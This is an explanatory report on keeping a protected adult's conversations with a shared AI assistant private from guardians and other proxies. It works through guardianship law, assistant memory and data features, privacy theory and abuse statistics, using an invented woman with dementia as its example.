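# Privacy of a protected person from their own guardian within a shared AI assistant

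## Who shares the assistant, and what could a guardian see in it?

A shared AI assistant is a conversational program that serves one person and gives someone else some access to it or control over it. Many families share one for convenience. Sharing has more serious consequences when the main user is a protected person, an adult for whom someone else has legal authority to make some or all decisions, as can happen with dementia or an intellectual disability. Anyone with authority to act for that adult is a proxy. A proxy often has good reason to look at the assistant's records, since they may contain the first sign of an unpaid bill or a missed dose. The same access can expose anything the protected person has confided, including complaints about the proxy.

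*When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy site, asks who may review a user's AI conversations once that user becomes incapacitated. It describes legal regimes as uneven or silent on such matters and adds that relatives may gain access whatever the legal position.

Ruth, an invented example, is 78 and has moderate dementia. Her son is her financial proxy, with legal authority over her money and property only. Her niece is her health proxy and can make only medical decisions for her. All three use one assistant, through a speaker in Ruth's kitchen and an app on their phones. Ruth asks it what day it is, whether the gas bill has gone out and whether the new pill is the one that makes her dizzy. In the evenings she talks to it for company, sometimes about her son.

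### Who may decide what

In the United States, Ruth's son and niece could have gained their authority in several ways, and other people around her might have a narrower role or none.

| Role | Source of the authority | What the role covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | A court | Care, treatment, where the person lives | Money, if the court has named a conservator for it |
| Conservator | A court | Money and property | Medical and personal decisions |
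| Agent under a power of attorney | A document that the person signs | Whatever the document names, such as finances or health care | Anything the document leaves out |
| Representative payee | The Social Security Administration | Social Security and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) benefits | Pensions, wages, other property, medical care |
| Informal caregiver | No legal appointment | Practical help | All decisions that need legal authority |

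Sources use "guardian" and "conservator" differently. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, separates the two as the table does, but notes that some states use other terms. *Considering a financial caregiver?* (2021), a guide from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), uses both words for a person who manages money. It also explains that a court can split responsibility for money and health care between two people or give both to one.

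Washington State has enacted a version of the model act. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 11.130.330 Powers of guardian for adult*, a guardian may choose where the adult lives, consent to treatment and receive identifiable health information, unless the court has ordered otherwise. Some steps need further authority, such as a specific court order to move the adult out of state. The section's list of powers does not mention reading the adult's letters or opening the adult's online accounts. That omission does not prohibit either one, and the legal limits on access need separate treatment. If Ruth had signed a health care power of attorney naming her niece, and a court later made her son guardian, he would have to defer to the niece's decisions on treatment.

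A power of attorney does not take away the person's own rights, and it typically involves no finding about their competence, according to the Social Security Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Representative Payees*. A durable power of attorney takes effect when the person signs it, according to the CFPB, while a springing one leaves the person in charge for as long as they can make sound decisions. Ruth's son might therefore have full authority over her bank account in years when Ruth could lawfully use it herself.

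This is probably the most realistic version of her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025) cites a 2016 study of retirees aged 70 or older that found about 63% of those with dementia or mild cognitive impairment had granted a health power of attorney. About 9% of those with dementia had a representative payee. So a design that covers only court appointees would miss a large share of the people who hold authority over an older user.

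The representative payee has the narrowest formal role. Treasury rules do not recognize a general power of attorney for regular benefit payments, so Ruth's son would have to apply to the Social Security Administration before he could manage her benefits. His appointment would not give him any say over her pension or let him veto every purchase. The agency tells payees that once they have met the beneficiary's current needs, the beneficiary has a right to some spending money, even for things the payee dislikes. In fiscal year 2024, about 5.7 million payees managed benefits for 7.7 million people.

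An informal caregiver may have no legal power but a lot of practical access. For example, if a neighbor set up Ruth's speaker, they may know the password.

### Capacity depends on the decision

Ruth's diagnosis does not show which decisions she can no longer make. Capacity here means the ability to make a particular decision, and a person can have it for one decision but not another. The Arc of Washington (2024), a disability organization, notes that courts can appoint limited guardians for people who can manage "in some ways but not in others". It suggests asking whether the person understands that a particular decision needs to be made, what the options are and what each would lead to, and whether the person could learn to make the decision. Ruth may fail that test for refinancing her house and easily pass it for deciding whom to phone.

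Washington's statute applies the same idea to the appointment of a guardian. Under *RCW 11.130.265 Basis for appointment of guardian for adult* (2023), a medical diagnosis alone is not enough to appoint one. The court may give a guardian only the powers that the adult's demonstrated needs require, and it may not create a full guardianship where a limited one would do. It must also find that the adult cannot manage "even with appropriate supportive services, technological assistance, or supported decision making". The section does not mention AI, but an assistant that reads Ruth her mail and explains her options could arguably count as technological assistance. If so, the assistant would help her keep making her own decisions, and a proxy's surveillance might discourage her from using it.

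Capacity also changes. *RCW 11.130.325 Duties of guardian for adult* requires a guardian in Washington to tell the court immediately if the adult can again exercise rights that the court had removed. The Social Security Administration can also revise its view of whether a beneficiary needs a payee. Both rules suit changes that last long enough for an institution to act on them. Suppose Ruth is clear at breakfast and confused by evening. A court order won't change with her condition during the day, and a privacy setting fixed once, on her worst evening, would treat her as confused at breakfast too.

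The same Washington section gives a conscientious guardian a reason to want more information. Guardians must stay in contact with the adult, including through regular visits, to know the adult's abilities, needs and health. A weekly digest from the assistant would be an easy way to learn some of this. But guardians must also become or remain "personally acquainted with the adult", which a digest cannot replace. The section also restricts them to decisions that the adult's limitations make necessary.

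### What the assistant holds

What a guardian could see varies by product, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, show the range. The obvious records are Ruth's transcripts, which contain what she typed or said and what the assistant replied.

A smart speaker also records voices. The Independent reported that Alexa devices now send all recordings to Amazon's cloud, after Amazon withdrew a setting that had let some devices process them locally. Users can still choose not to have the recordings saved, but transcripts may remain. According to an older Amazon post, *Alexa makes privacy even easier*, transcripts could still be reviewed for 30 days after a user had chosen not to save recordings. Alexa's Voice ID can recognize who is speaking, which an assistant would need to do first to keep Ruth's requests apart from her son's in a shared kitchen. But WFTV, a Florida television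 station, reported that users must allow Amazon to save recordings to get Voice ID's full function.

An assistant also produces derived data, meaning the summaries, saved memories, alerts and inferences it draws from conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes saved memories, which the system stores separately from the chats they came from, and a memory summary, which gives a high-level view and may omit details that the assistant can still use. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. Suppose Ruth tells the assistant that her son shouted at her over a bank card, then deletes the conversation. A saved note that she is afraid of him could remain. To remove it, she would have to know that the note existed and delete it separately, which many users without dementia would also find difficult.

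Connected records may reveal more than anything Ruth says. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, US users can link bank accounts and credit reports to see spending by category, bills, subscriptions and net worth. ChatGPT cannot move money, but it can save "financial memories" from what users tell it, such as a debt to a relative. Credit monitoring can also alert them to a new account or address. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* covers hospital records, Apple Health data, and lists of conditions, medications and family history. The assistant may send an unprompted update when a new medical record arrives.

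OpenAI intends the health connection for the user's own records and advises anyone exploring another person's information to use a separate account, or a separate project whose memory stays inside it. Ruth's family has instead connected her records to a shared login. Once health data is connected, ChatGPT may use it in any conversation where it is relevant and the user's settings allow it. Ruth's son could therefore ask about the household budget and get an answer that draws on her prescriptions, although his authority covers only money.

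Using an assistant creates records besides the text of the conversation. OpenAI's privacy policy for South Korea (2026) lists the date and time of each request, the features used, the type of device, the IP address and location information among the data the company collects. The company holds these records, and other users can't necessarily open them. But if a product showed a proxy even a small part of them, the proxy would learn, without reading the conversation, that Ruth was awake at two in the morning and how long she talked.

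Some of the assistant's information about Ruth will have come from other people. McInerney, a lawyer for families with disabled members, observes in *Privacy, Consent, and Data Security* that relatives type diagnoses, behavior and bank details into AI tools with no formal consent process and no record of who agreed to what. The niece may have described Ruth's decline at length to ask a sensible question about it. If so, the assistant then holds her account alongside Ruth's own, and Ruth may never learn of it.

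### How a proxy gets in

What Ruth's son can see depends less on his legal title than on how the family set up the account.

The simplest arrangement is a shared password. He signs in as Ruth, sees what she sees, and can delete it or change the settings. His authority over money doesn't affect what he can see. The system doesn't identify him separately, so nobody can easily establish later which of them opened or erased a conversation.

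A linked account with full view gives him his own login but lets him see just as much. The provider can at least record who looked at what and withdraw his access without locking Ruth out.

A linked account can also have a limited scope, which restricts the proxy to a stated set of data and actions. The son might see bills and balances while the niece sees medications and appointments. In theory, this arrangement fits the legal roles best, but it is the hardest to build because a single remark can fall into several categories. If Ruth tells the assistant that she skipped her tablets because her son says she cannot afford them, the remark concerns her health and her money, and it may also be evidence against him. Permission to act can also be set separately from access to content, so a proxy might be able to switch off a feature without reading any conversation, or read everything without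 being able to change it.

Alerts without content go further. The proxy learns that something has happened but cannot open the conversation behind it. Banks already use a similar arrangement, called a trusted contact. The CFPB explains that a financial institution notifies this person if it sees signs of exploitation, but the person gets no access to the money. Similarly, an assistant could tell the niece that Ruth has mentioned a fall and leave out the rest. But even an alert without content reveals information. A notice to the son that his mother had asked for help would be enough to start an argument, or worse.

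All of these arrangements control which screens a proxy can open, but a proxy may be able to learn the same things by asking the assistant. According to OpenAI's help page, users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. If Ruth's son asks this on her login, or asks the kitchen speaker, an assistant that cannot tell who is asking has no basis for answering him differently. This is an inference from how the feature works, not a measurement of how often leaks occur. The same reasoning applies to linked accounts, where hiding the transcript from the son accomplishes little if the assistant he talks to draws on memories made from it. Even if he doesn't intend to pry, a personalized answer to an innocent question can reveal what Ruth said.

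Designers of a shared assistant therefore have to answer two questions. The first is what to hide from each proxy, given that Ruth's son and niece hold different powers and neither needs to know everything she says. The second is how Ruth could report abuse if one of them were mistreating her, without that person finding out. She would need a confidential channel, a way to seek help through the assistant that leaves no trace the proxy can see, whether in a transcript, a saved memory, an alert or the assistant's answer to a casual question.

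## Why should a person under guardianship keep anything private from the guardian?

Before anyone can decide what to hide from Ruth's son or niece, there has to be a reason to hide anything from them. The main argument begins with why a proxy has authority at all:

1. A proxy receives authority for a purpose, such as paying bills or consenting to treatment.
2. That purpose justifies access to the information it needs, and no more.
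3. Everything else stays with the protected person, who does not have to justify keeping it private.

The argument for privacy is easiest to accept when a proxy has narrow powers. Ruth's son can pay the gas bill without reading what she tells the assistant about her dizziness. The case is harder for a guardian with full powers over her care, because nearly anything Ruth says could be relevant to it.

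### Authority has a purpose

US guardianship law offers good support for the idea that authority has a purpose. The Uniform Law Commission's summary of its model act, *The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2017), describes a guardian as a fiduciary, someone who must always act for the other person's benefit. The model act has legal force only in states that enact it, and states change it when they do. Kansas enacted its own version, effective January 1, 2026, according to the Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2025). An earlier draft, the Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024), prints the uniform text with its official comments and marks the Kansas changes.

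Washington's rule that a guardian may make only the decisions that the adult's limitations make necessary comes from Section 313 of the uniform text. The official comment applies this rule even to a full guardian, who may hold every power in the act. A court must also name some powers specifically in order to grant them. For example, an order granting "all powers available under state law" does not authorize the guardian to consent to the adult's adoption.

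Third parties can check these limits. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the uniform guardianship, conservatorship, and other protective arrangements act* (2023), a bill to adopt the model act, requires the court to state them on the letters of office, the record that certifies a guardian's authority. An assistant's provider could in principle match a guardian's access to that record.

Section 313 covers an adult's support, care, education, health and welfare, and "welfare" alone is so broad that it seems to rule out almost nothing. But under the act, it also matters whether the adult's limitations make the guardian's decision necessary. If Ruth can decide for herself whom to phone, a guardian has no decision to make about her calls and no evident need for information about them.

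### From deciding to seeing

It is less certain that a guardian's authority includes access to information, because the act mostly concerns decisions. The only default power plainly about information is the power to receive health information. One could argue that the drafters would not have needed to list it if authority over care already included access to everything. But they may have listed it only to remove doubt, so its inclusion suggests, but does not prove, that a guardian's access is limited.

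States have begun to address digital records separately. The Kansas committee proposed requiring a guardian to get court authorization to access the adult's digital assets, a rule that does not come from the uniform text. The Washington State Legislature's *Disclosure of digital assets to guardian or conservator of incapacitated person* gives a guardian access to digital assets but excludes the content of electronic communications unless a court orders otherwise. Under both rules, a guardian's general authority does not by itself determine access to digital records.

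The same act also contains the best legal argument for wider access. The 1997 version required guardians to consider the adult's values and preferences as far as they knew them. The 2017 version requires guardians to find out what these are, as far as they reasonably can. Ruth's conversations with the assistant may be the fullest record of her preferences, so a conscientious guardian could argue that the act practically requires reading them.

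While Ruth can still hold a conversation, her guardian can normally ask what she prefers instead of reading her transcripts, since he has to visit her regularly and involve her in decisions anyway. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the transcripts private, but it becomes much weaker once she cannot answer.

### What stays with the person

An adult under guardianship keeps some rights even if the court doesn't mention them. Under the uniform text, the adult keeps the right to vote and the right to marry unless the court makes findings that support removing them. Kansas deleted the court's option to remove either right.

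The act's most relevant rules cover contact with other people. A guardian may restrict the adult's visits, calls, mail, electronic communications or use of social media only if a court has specifically authorized the restriction, a protective order already limits contact with someone, or the guardian has good cause to believe that a particular person poses a risk of significant physical, psychological or financial harm. A restriction based on such a risk can last up to seven business days if the person is a relative or existing friend, and up to 60 days for anyone else. Washington State law similarly preserves the adult's right to "freely communicate and interact with other persons".

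None of these provisions mentions monitoring, so a guardian who reads all of Ruth's messages but blocks none could claim that he has restricted nothing. But the act also gives Ruth the right to seek the guardian's removal and to choose a lawyer to help her do so, and the court must tell her this in plain language and at least 16-point type. The right to seek removal is much less useful if the guardian can read her complaint while she is drafting it. The Uniform Law Commission's summary describes relatives and others who receive notice of suspect actions as "extra sets of eyes and ears for the court". The act's design suggests fairly strongly that lawmakers expected guardians to need watching and would not want them to supervise every report about themselves.

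This protection has a gap when it comes to AI assistants. The act protects interactions "with others", and a court might decide that talking to software doesn't count. The act would probably protect a message to her sister that Ruth dictates through the assistant, but it might not cover what she tells the assistant alone in the evening, even though that could be more revealing.

### The UN disability convention

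The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities starts from the person's rights rather than the guardian's powers. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Article 1 includes people with long-term mental or intellectual impairments, which would describe many people with dementia.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. States must give them access to support in using it. Safeguards must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence, and be proportionate to the person's circumstances. The UN committee that monitors the treaty reads Article 12 as requiring states to replace guardianship with supported decision-making. Some governments reject that reading.

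Article 16 requires states to protect people with disabilities from exploitation, violence and abuse, inside and outside the home. It can support arguments for or against a guardian's access. Ruth may need more oversight from her guardian to protect her from a telephone scammer, but if the guardian is abusive, she may need a conversation that the guardian cannot see.

Article 22 is the most direct. It prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with the person's privacy, home, correspondence "or other types of communication", according to the text reproduced in *Article 22 Respect for privacy*, a page from the UN regional commission ESCWA. The protection applies regardless of living arrangements, so Ruth would not lose it by moving in with her son. States must also protect disabled people's personal and health information on an equal basis with others. According to *Respect for privacy*,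 a commentary on the article, Article 22 follows Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, with a few small differences. It therefore mostly confirms that people do not lose a general human right because they have a disability.

A guardian could still argue under this wording that a court has authorized his access, which would probably make the interference lawful. He would also have to show that it is not arbitrary, and reading everything because some of it might be useful is hard to reconcile with the proportionality that Article 12 requires. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, so an American court would not be bound to apply it to Ruth.

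### One remark, several recipients

The purpose-limit argument needs a way to handle a remark that serves several purposes. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that protecting privacy means respecting the norms of the setting in which information moves. Nissenbaum (2007) cites legal and medical confidentiality as examples of such norms that professions have written down. A patient who describes a rash to a doctor would expect the doctor to tell a nurse, but not the patient's employer.

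*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) lists the five features that the theory uses to describe any flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms on which it flows. Ruth's remark that she skipped her tablets because her son says she cannot afford them is an example of such a flow.

| Feature | Ruth tells the assistant | The assistant tells her niece | The assistant tells her son |
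|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ruth | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant | Her health proxy | Her financial proxy |
| Subject | Ruth and her son | Ruth and her son | Ruth and the recipient himself |
| Type of information | Health, money, a possible complaint | The same, unless the assistant leaves something out | The same, unless the assistant leaves something out |
| Terms of sharing | Probably in confidence | For decisions about treatment | For managing her money |

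Under the theory, an analyst judges a new technology by finding an older setting that resembles it and asking whether the flow of information follows the norms of that setting. A flow that breaks those norms is suspect, but the analyst may still accept it if it serves general moral and political values or the purposes of the setting.

Suppose the closest precedent for talking to the assistant is a conversation with a home care aide. Many people would expect an aide to tell the niece about missed tablets, even if Ruth had mentioned them in confidence, because treatment depends on knowing about them. The niece would also need to know that Ruth missed them because of the cost. Otherwise, she might conclude that Ruth was forgetful and buy a pill dispenser.

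Sharing Ruth's remark with her son seems different. He has a legitimate interest in knowing that his mother thinks she is short of money. But her exact words also accuse him of something, and passing them on could expose her to retaliation. If he is innocent and Ruth misunderstood a comment about the budget, hiding the remark denies him a chance to correct the misunderstanding. The niece can talk to him about the cost of the tablets without showing him the conversation, which solves part of the problem if she does it tactfully.

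Diamantis cites James Rule's objection to contextual integrity that conscientious analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. In this example, the conclusion depends mostly on what the assistant is compared to. If it resembles a diary more than a care aide, even the niece should hear nothing, but if it resembles a notebook on the kitchen table, the son may read it too.

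A more serious problem is that the theory starts from existing norms. Diamantis also cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte's argument that an analysis based on norms can miss the particular privacy concerns of vulnerable people. In a family where everyone has always read Grandma's mail, her wish to keep a conversation private would look abnormal. Diamantis's own criticism concerns companies, which he expects to win disputes over ambiguous norms because they can afford to argue them. A guardian with a lawyer could have a similar advantage over Ruth.

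Contextual integrity is therefore more useful for describing a flow of information than for deciding whether to allow it. It shows that "health information" is too crude a label for what Ruth said, and that the same words can be appropriate to share with one recipient and dangerous to share with another. The decision still has to start from the recipient's legal purpose, since otherwise a family's habits could expand a proxy's authority indefinitely.

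### The case for full access

A guardian may want to see everything in order to meet their responsibilities, rather than out of curiosity or a wish for control. The uniform act requires guardians to use reasonable care, diligence and prudence, to monitor the quality of the adult's services, and to protect the adult's property, by starting a court proceeding if necessary. If Ruth sends her savings to a stranger, people will ask why her guardian didn't notice. It seems unfair to hold guardians responsible for dangers that the system prevented them from seeing.

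The duty, however, is one of reasonable care, which does not require a guardian to prevent every bad outcome. The act's drafters removed the 1997 instruction to act in the adult's best interest at all times because, according to the official comment, it could lead guardians to choose whatever seemed objectively "safest". Synapse, an Australian brain injury organization, uses the phrase "dignity of risk" for people's right to make decisions that may harm them. It also warns that a pattern of harmful decisions may be a sign of impaired capacity, so the principle does not excuse every danger. It protects Ruth well when she understands that a gift to her neighbor may leave her short, but much less when she mistakes a scammer on the phone for her bank.

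A stronger argument for full access is that Ruth may not recognize a scam or a symptom, so her guardian cannot rely on her to decide which ones to report. Access can also improve care. PatientEngagementHIT's *Why Patient Portal Proxy Accounts Are Key for Dementia Patients*, a trade article, cites a research note in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found patient portals effective in managing dementia care. A patient portal is a website or app where patients see their health records.

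But someone can notice a warning sign without the guardian reading every conversation. The assistant could send alerts without sharing the conversation itself, to the niece about chest pain or to the son about an unusual payment request. Some signs are visible only over time, such as a gradual change in how Ruth speaks or a new friend whose requests get slightly larger each week. A relative who knows her well might see the pattern in ordinary talk that an automated alert would miss. Privacy therefore carries a real risk that such signs go unnoticed, and the size of that risk depends on how many warnings the assistant misses.

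Full access also assumes that the guardian will understand the record and use it well. *Competency to Decide for Another* (2020), a law article, points out that a guardian or an agent under a power of attorney can become impaired too, and describes spouses who appoint each other as a fairly standard case. A guardian may also be harming the protected person. In either case, giving the guardian the whole record makes the protected person more dependent on someone who may be unable or unwilling to help.

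The remaining argument for full access is that partial information leads to bad decisions. A guardian who sees a large cash withdrawal but not the conversation about a grandson's birthday may suspect theft, restrict Ruth's spending and spoil his present. This is a fair objection to crude filters. A strict division between health and money would have hidden the reason for the missed tablets from the niece, who needed it. A good limit has to be based on what the guardian needs to know for each decision, even when the relevant fact comes from another category.

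Reading more of Ruth's conversations with the assistant does not always help her guardian make better decisions. Ruth may say in the evening that nobody has visited for weeks when her niece came that morning. Her guardian can also misread a complete record, especially if he searches it for support for what he already believes. If Ruth learns that he reads the conversations, she may stop confiding in the assistant, and he would then have full access to a record in which she is less honest.

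Medicine already accepts some private conversation within shared care. In *An Untapped Potential in Primary Care*, a study based on interviews with clinicians, one described asking a companion to wait outside before raising anything sensitive with the patient. This is one person's account, so it can't establish how common the practice is, but it does show how a clinician can work with a caregiver without letting the caregiver hear everything.

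### A framework from patient portals

In *Patient portal access for caregivers of adult and geriatric patients*, Ganta, Appel and Genes (2023) propose an ethical framework for a similar problem. They regard caregivers as vital members of the care team and argue that health technology should support them. Because patients may not want to share everything, they also argue that institutions must give proxies separate accounts and provide controls that limit what those accounts display. Finally, because access to technology is unequal, they argue that providers should keep several ways of communicating with patients, so that those who do not use a portal can still reach them.

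The framework would rule out the shared password in Ruth's case. Her son and niece would each have their own login with limited access, and Ruth could get help without using the assistant. The separate logins are meant to let caregivers stay involved while Ruth keeps her privacy.

The framework is an ethical argument about health-care institutions, and Ganta and colleagues present no new data to test it. It applies only partly to an AI assistant, because a portal mainly holds records and messages about care, whereas Ruth's assistant also holds remarks about her marriage and relatives. Controls on what a proxy's account displays would have to cover the assistant's answers too.

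The framework also depends on someone setting the controls. Ruth can do this while she understands the choice. After that, another person has to choose for her and needs a standard for doing so.

### What Ruth would choose, or what is best for her

Guardianship law has two standards for such decisions. Substituted judgment means making the decision the person would have made if able. Best interests means choosing what is best for the person, taking into account what a reasonable person in that situation would consider.

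The 2017 act requires a guardian to start with substituted judgment, which means considering the adult's past and current directions, opinions, values, religious beliefs and actions, and then making the choice the adult would make. The guardian turns to the adult's best interests only if that choice can't be worked out or would unreasonably harm or endanger the adult's welfare or interests. The act applies this order to decisions a guardian makes for the adult, so using it to decide what the guardian may read extends the rule.

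Substituted judgment and best interests can give different answers. Suppose Ruth tells the assistant about a love affair from before her marriage, which she kept from her family for fifty years. Under substituted judgment, her son clearly shouldn't be told. The answer under best interests is less certain, because a well-meaning guardian might think the story would help carers understand why she calls out an unfamiliar name at night, and might not see what she loses if they know. The possible benefit of a disclosure is easier to describe than the loss of privacy is to measure, so the best-interests standard tends to favor access. It need not do so if the guardian also counts Ruth's interest in having somewhere safe to talk.

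Substituted judgment can also widen access. If Ruth had always shown her son her bank statements and asked him to read her letters, she might well have let him see conversations he does not need for his duties. That access would rest on her permission rather than his authority. The purpose limit applies to what a proxy may see without her agreement, so she remains free to share more.

Ruth's son is poorly placed to judge what she would have shared. According to the official comment on the uniform act, people deciding for others typically choose what they would want for themselves. A son who feels he has nothing to hide may sincerely conclude that his mother would not mind. He also gains the access, and he may not notice that he is substituting his preferences for hers. Instructions Ruth recorded while she could still give them would be better evidence than his prediction.

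Advanced dementia weakens almost every part of the argument. Ruth may be unable to describe a pain, answer a question about her wishes or remember that she wanted something private. Her care then requires much more information, so the purpose limit permits more access. It would still exclude things her care does not need, such as the old love affair. Being watched might also upset her, even if she could not explain why. But because she can no longer exercise much control, the case for privacy now relies on her dignity, her earlier wishes and whatever distress she shows. Anyone who doubts that earlier wishes should bind a person who has forgotten them will find this case less convincing.

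Ruth's earlier and present wishes may also conflict. According to Illinois Legal Aid Online's *Making decisions for an adult*, a guardian in Illinois must follow the adult's current wishes if they would not cause substantial harm and are consistent enough with what the adult would have wanted if competent. If Ruth guarded her privacy all her life but now hands her phone to anyone who asks, this rule gives her guardian reason to hesitate before reading it.

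The opposite change is more troubling. Suppose Ruth had always been open with her son and now hides the phone when he enters the room. Dementia could be making her suspicious, or she could have a good reason to fear him. Her son cannot settle this by reading her conversations, because if he is a danger to her, reading them adds to that danger.

Under the uniform act, a guardian must file a care plan with the court within 60 days of appointment, and the adult and others the court names receive a copy and may object. The plan must describe the services and supports the guardian expects to arrange. A guardian could also use it to state which of the assistant's records he wants to see and why. The act does not require this, but including it would let a judge and other relatives examine the request before he started reading.

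## How often is the person with access the one who does harm?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often proxies abuse the people they act for. Researchers have mostly counted abuse by relatives and caregivers, without recording whether the abuser also held legal authority. Those counts are still useful because many proxies are relatives, like Ruth's son and niece. The counts suggest that abuse by someone close is too common for a designer to assume a relative's access is safe.

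For older people in general, the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Abuse of older people* (2024) reports the results of a large international review, and *National Elder Abuse Prevalence Study* (Qu, Kaspiew and colleagues, 2021) gives the results of Australia's first national survey. For people with dementia, *Prevalence of Elder Abuse and Neglect of Persons with Dementia* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pools 27 studies, and *Abusive episodes among home-dwelling persons with dementia and their informal caregivers* (Steinsheim, Saga and colleagues, 2022) is based on Norwegian caregivers' reports of their own behavior. For adults with intellectual disabilities, *Prevalence of Sexual Abuse in Adults with Intellectual Disability* (Tomsa, Gutu and colleagues, 2021) pools 25 articles but covers only sexual abuse.

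| Source | Sample | What counted as abuse | Period | Rate | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | People aged 60 and over in the community; 52 studies in 28 countries | Harm or distress within a relationship of trust | Past year | 15.7% | No breakdown |
| Qu and colleagues | 7,000 Australians aged 65 and over in the community | Financial, physical, sexual or psychological abuse, or neglect | Past year | 15% | Adult children 18%, their partners 7%, grandchildren 4%, intimate partners about 10% |
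| Sun and colleagues | 11,246 pairs of a person with dementia and a caregiver | Varied by study | No common period given | 41% | Caregivers, judging by the use of pairs |
| Steinsheim and colleagues | 549 relatives and friends caring for someone with dementia at home | Any one of 27 listed acts | Past year | 66.3% | The caregivers themselves |
| Tomsa and colleagues | Adults with intellectual disabilities | Sexual abuse | Adulthood | 32.9% | Not part of the pooled rate |

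These rates measure different things, so they do not show that dementia multiplies the risk of abuse by three or four. In Norway, a caregiver shouting once in a year counted as an abusive episode. In Australia, a single incident of financial, physical or sexual abuse was enough, but psychological abuse had to reach a threshold score based on how often it happened (Australian Institute of Family Studies, *National Elder Abuse Prevalence Study*, full report). *Behind Closed Doors* (Filipska-Blejder, Biercewicz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies and found reported rates of elder abuse from 2.2% to 81.2%, so any single percentage means little without its definition of abuse.

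### Relatives and money

Relatives do a large share of the harm, but not all of it. In Australia, friends, neighbors and acquaintances together made up about a quarter of perpetrators. Scimex's *How prevalent is elder abuse in Australia?*, a release about a later journal article on the survey, reports that half of all perpetrators were family members. The family categories in the table add up to only about 39%, so the article's figure probably includes some other relatives.

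Adult children made up 33% of the perpetrators of financial abuse, the largest group, and sons alone made up 24%. Only 2% of the respondents reported any financial abuse in the past year, so fewer than 1 in 100 reported it from an adult child. The international review found a higher rate of financial abuse, at 6.8%.

Ruth's son therefore belongs to the group that most often commits financial abuse, but he is still unlikely to be committing it. If the designers of a shared assistant assumed that every son was stealing, they would insult most sons and make it harder to pay Ruth's bills. Trusting every son, though, would fail the people whose sons really were stealing from them.

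Qu and colleagues did not cover people with cognitive impairment or people in residential care. Ruth could not have taken part, and her risk may be higher.

### People with dementia

Sun and colleagues found emotional abuse in 43% of pairs, neglect in 16% and physical abuse in 10%. The emotional abuse rate is slightly higher than the 41% for abuse overall, presumably because the two figures come from different sets of studies. They published their results as a conference abstract, which gives less detail than a full paper would.

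In the Norwegian survey, more than half of the caregivers had shouted at the person with dementia in the past year, and about 12% had threatened them. 9.4% reported physical abuse, 6.5% neglect, 3.9% financial abuse and 2.4% sexual abuse. Just over a third of caregivers had experienced aggression from the person they looked after, and these caregivers were more likely to report abusive acts, as were spouses and partners.

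The most common item under financial abuse was preventing the person from using their money or property as they wanted, which about 3.6% of caregivers reported. A financial proxy who stopped Ruth from wiring her savings to a scammer could truthfully report doing this. Steinsheim and colleagues acknowledge that an anonymous questionnaire can't show how serious an episode was or what led to it, and they treat all episodes equally.

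The survey may also have missed some abuse, because only 36% of the caregivers who received the questionnaire returned it, and people may not admit to theft or assault even anonymously.

It is less clear whether dementia itself raises the risk. Steinsheim and colleagues cite British and American research in which cognitive impairment raised the odds of abuse by between 1.2 and 6.24 times. But *Elder Abuse by Family Caregiver* (Yan, 2019) compared 592 people caring for an older relative with dementia and 101 caring for one without it, and found no significant difference in reported abuse. The second group was small, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Across both groups, about 53% of caregivers reported psychological aggression toward their relative and 11% reported physical assault.

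Moving Ruth to a nursing home would not remove the risk of abuse. In a review cited by WHO, 64.2% of staff in institutions said they had committed some form of abuse in the past year. Limits on access may therefore be as necessary for a care worker who helps residents use an assistant as for a relative.

### People with intellectual disabilities

The pooled rate of sexual abuse among adults with intellectual disabilities is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.7% to 43.0%. It covers abuse at any time in adulthood, so it is not directly comparable with the past-year rates for older people. Starke, Larsson and Punzi (2024) reviewed the literature on violence more broadly in *People with intellectual disability and their risk of exposure to violence* and concluded that people with intellectual disabilities are more exposed to it than others.

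*Interpersonal violence against people with intellectual disabilities in São Paulo, Brazil* gives some idea of who is responsible, breaking down official notifications from 2016 to 2022 by the perpetrator's relationship to the victim. For neglect or abandonment, mothers accounted for 29.3% and fathers for 15.4%. For sexual violence, friends and acquaintances were the largest group at 29.3%, while fathers accounted for 9.7% and stepfathers for 6.8%.

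These figures cover only reported cases, so they can't show how common violence is. They do show that who does the harm depends on the kind of harm. Hiding conversations from a parent who is also the guardian might help an adult report neglect. It would help less if a family friend were abusing the adult, because the adult might need the parent to find out.

People recorded as "caregivers" accounted for 5.7% of the neglect notifications and 1.0% of those for sexual violence. These figures probably understate the role of people who give care, since parents had their own categories.

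### Guardians and agents under a power of attorney

There is much less evidence about people with formal authority. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has investigated abuse by guardians several times. Its report *Guardianships* (2010) found hundreds of allegations from 1990 to 2010, in 45 states and Washington, DC, that guardians had neglected, physically abused or financially exploited the people in their care. In 20 closed cases that GAO selected, guardians had improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 victims. GAO chose cases that had ended in a finding of guilt or liability, so they don't show how common such abuse is.

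GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) concluded that the national extent of abuse by guardians was unknown. Court officials in the six states it consulted could not provide reliable figures on it, and national data were limited even on how many older adults had guardians. Officials and organizations told GAO that financial exploitation appeared to be one of the most common types of abuse.

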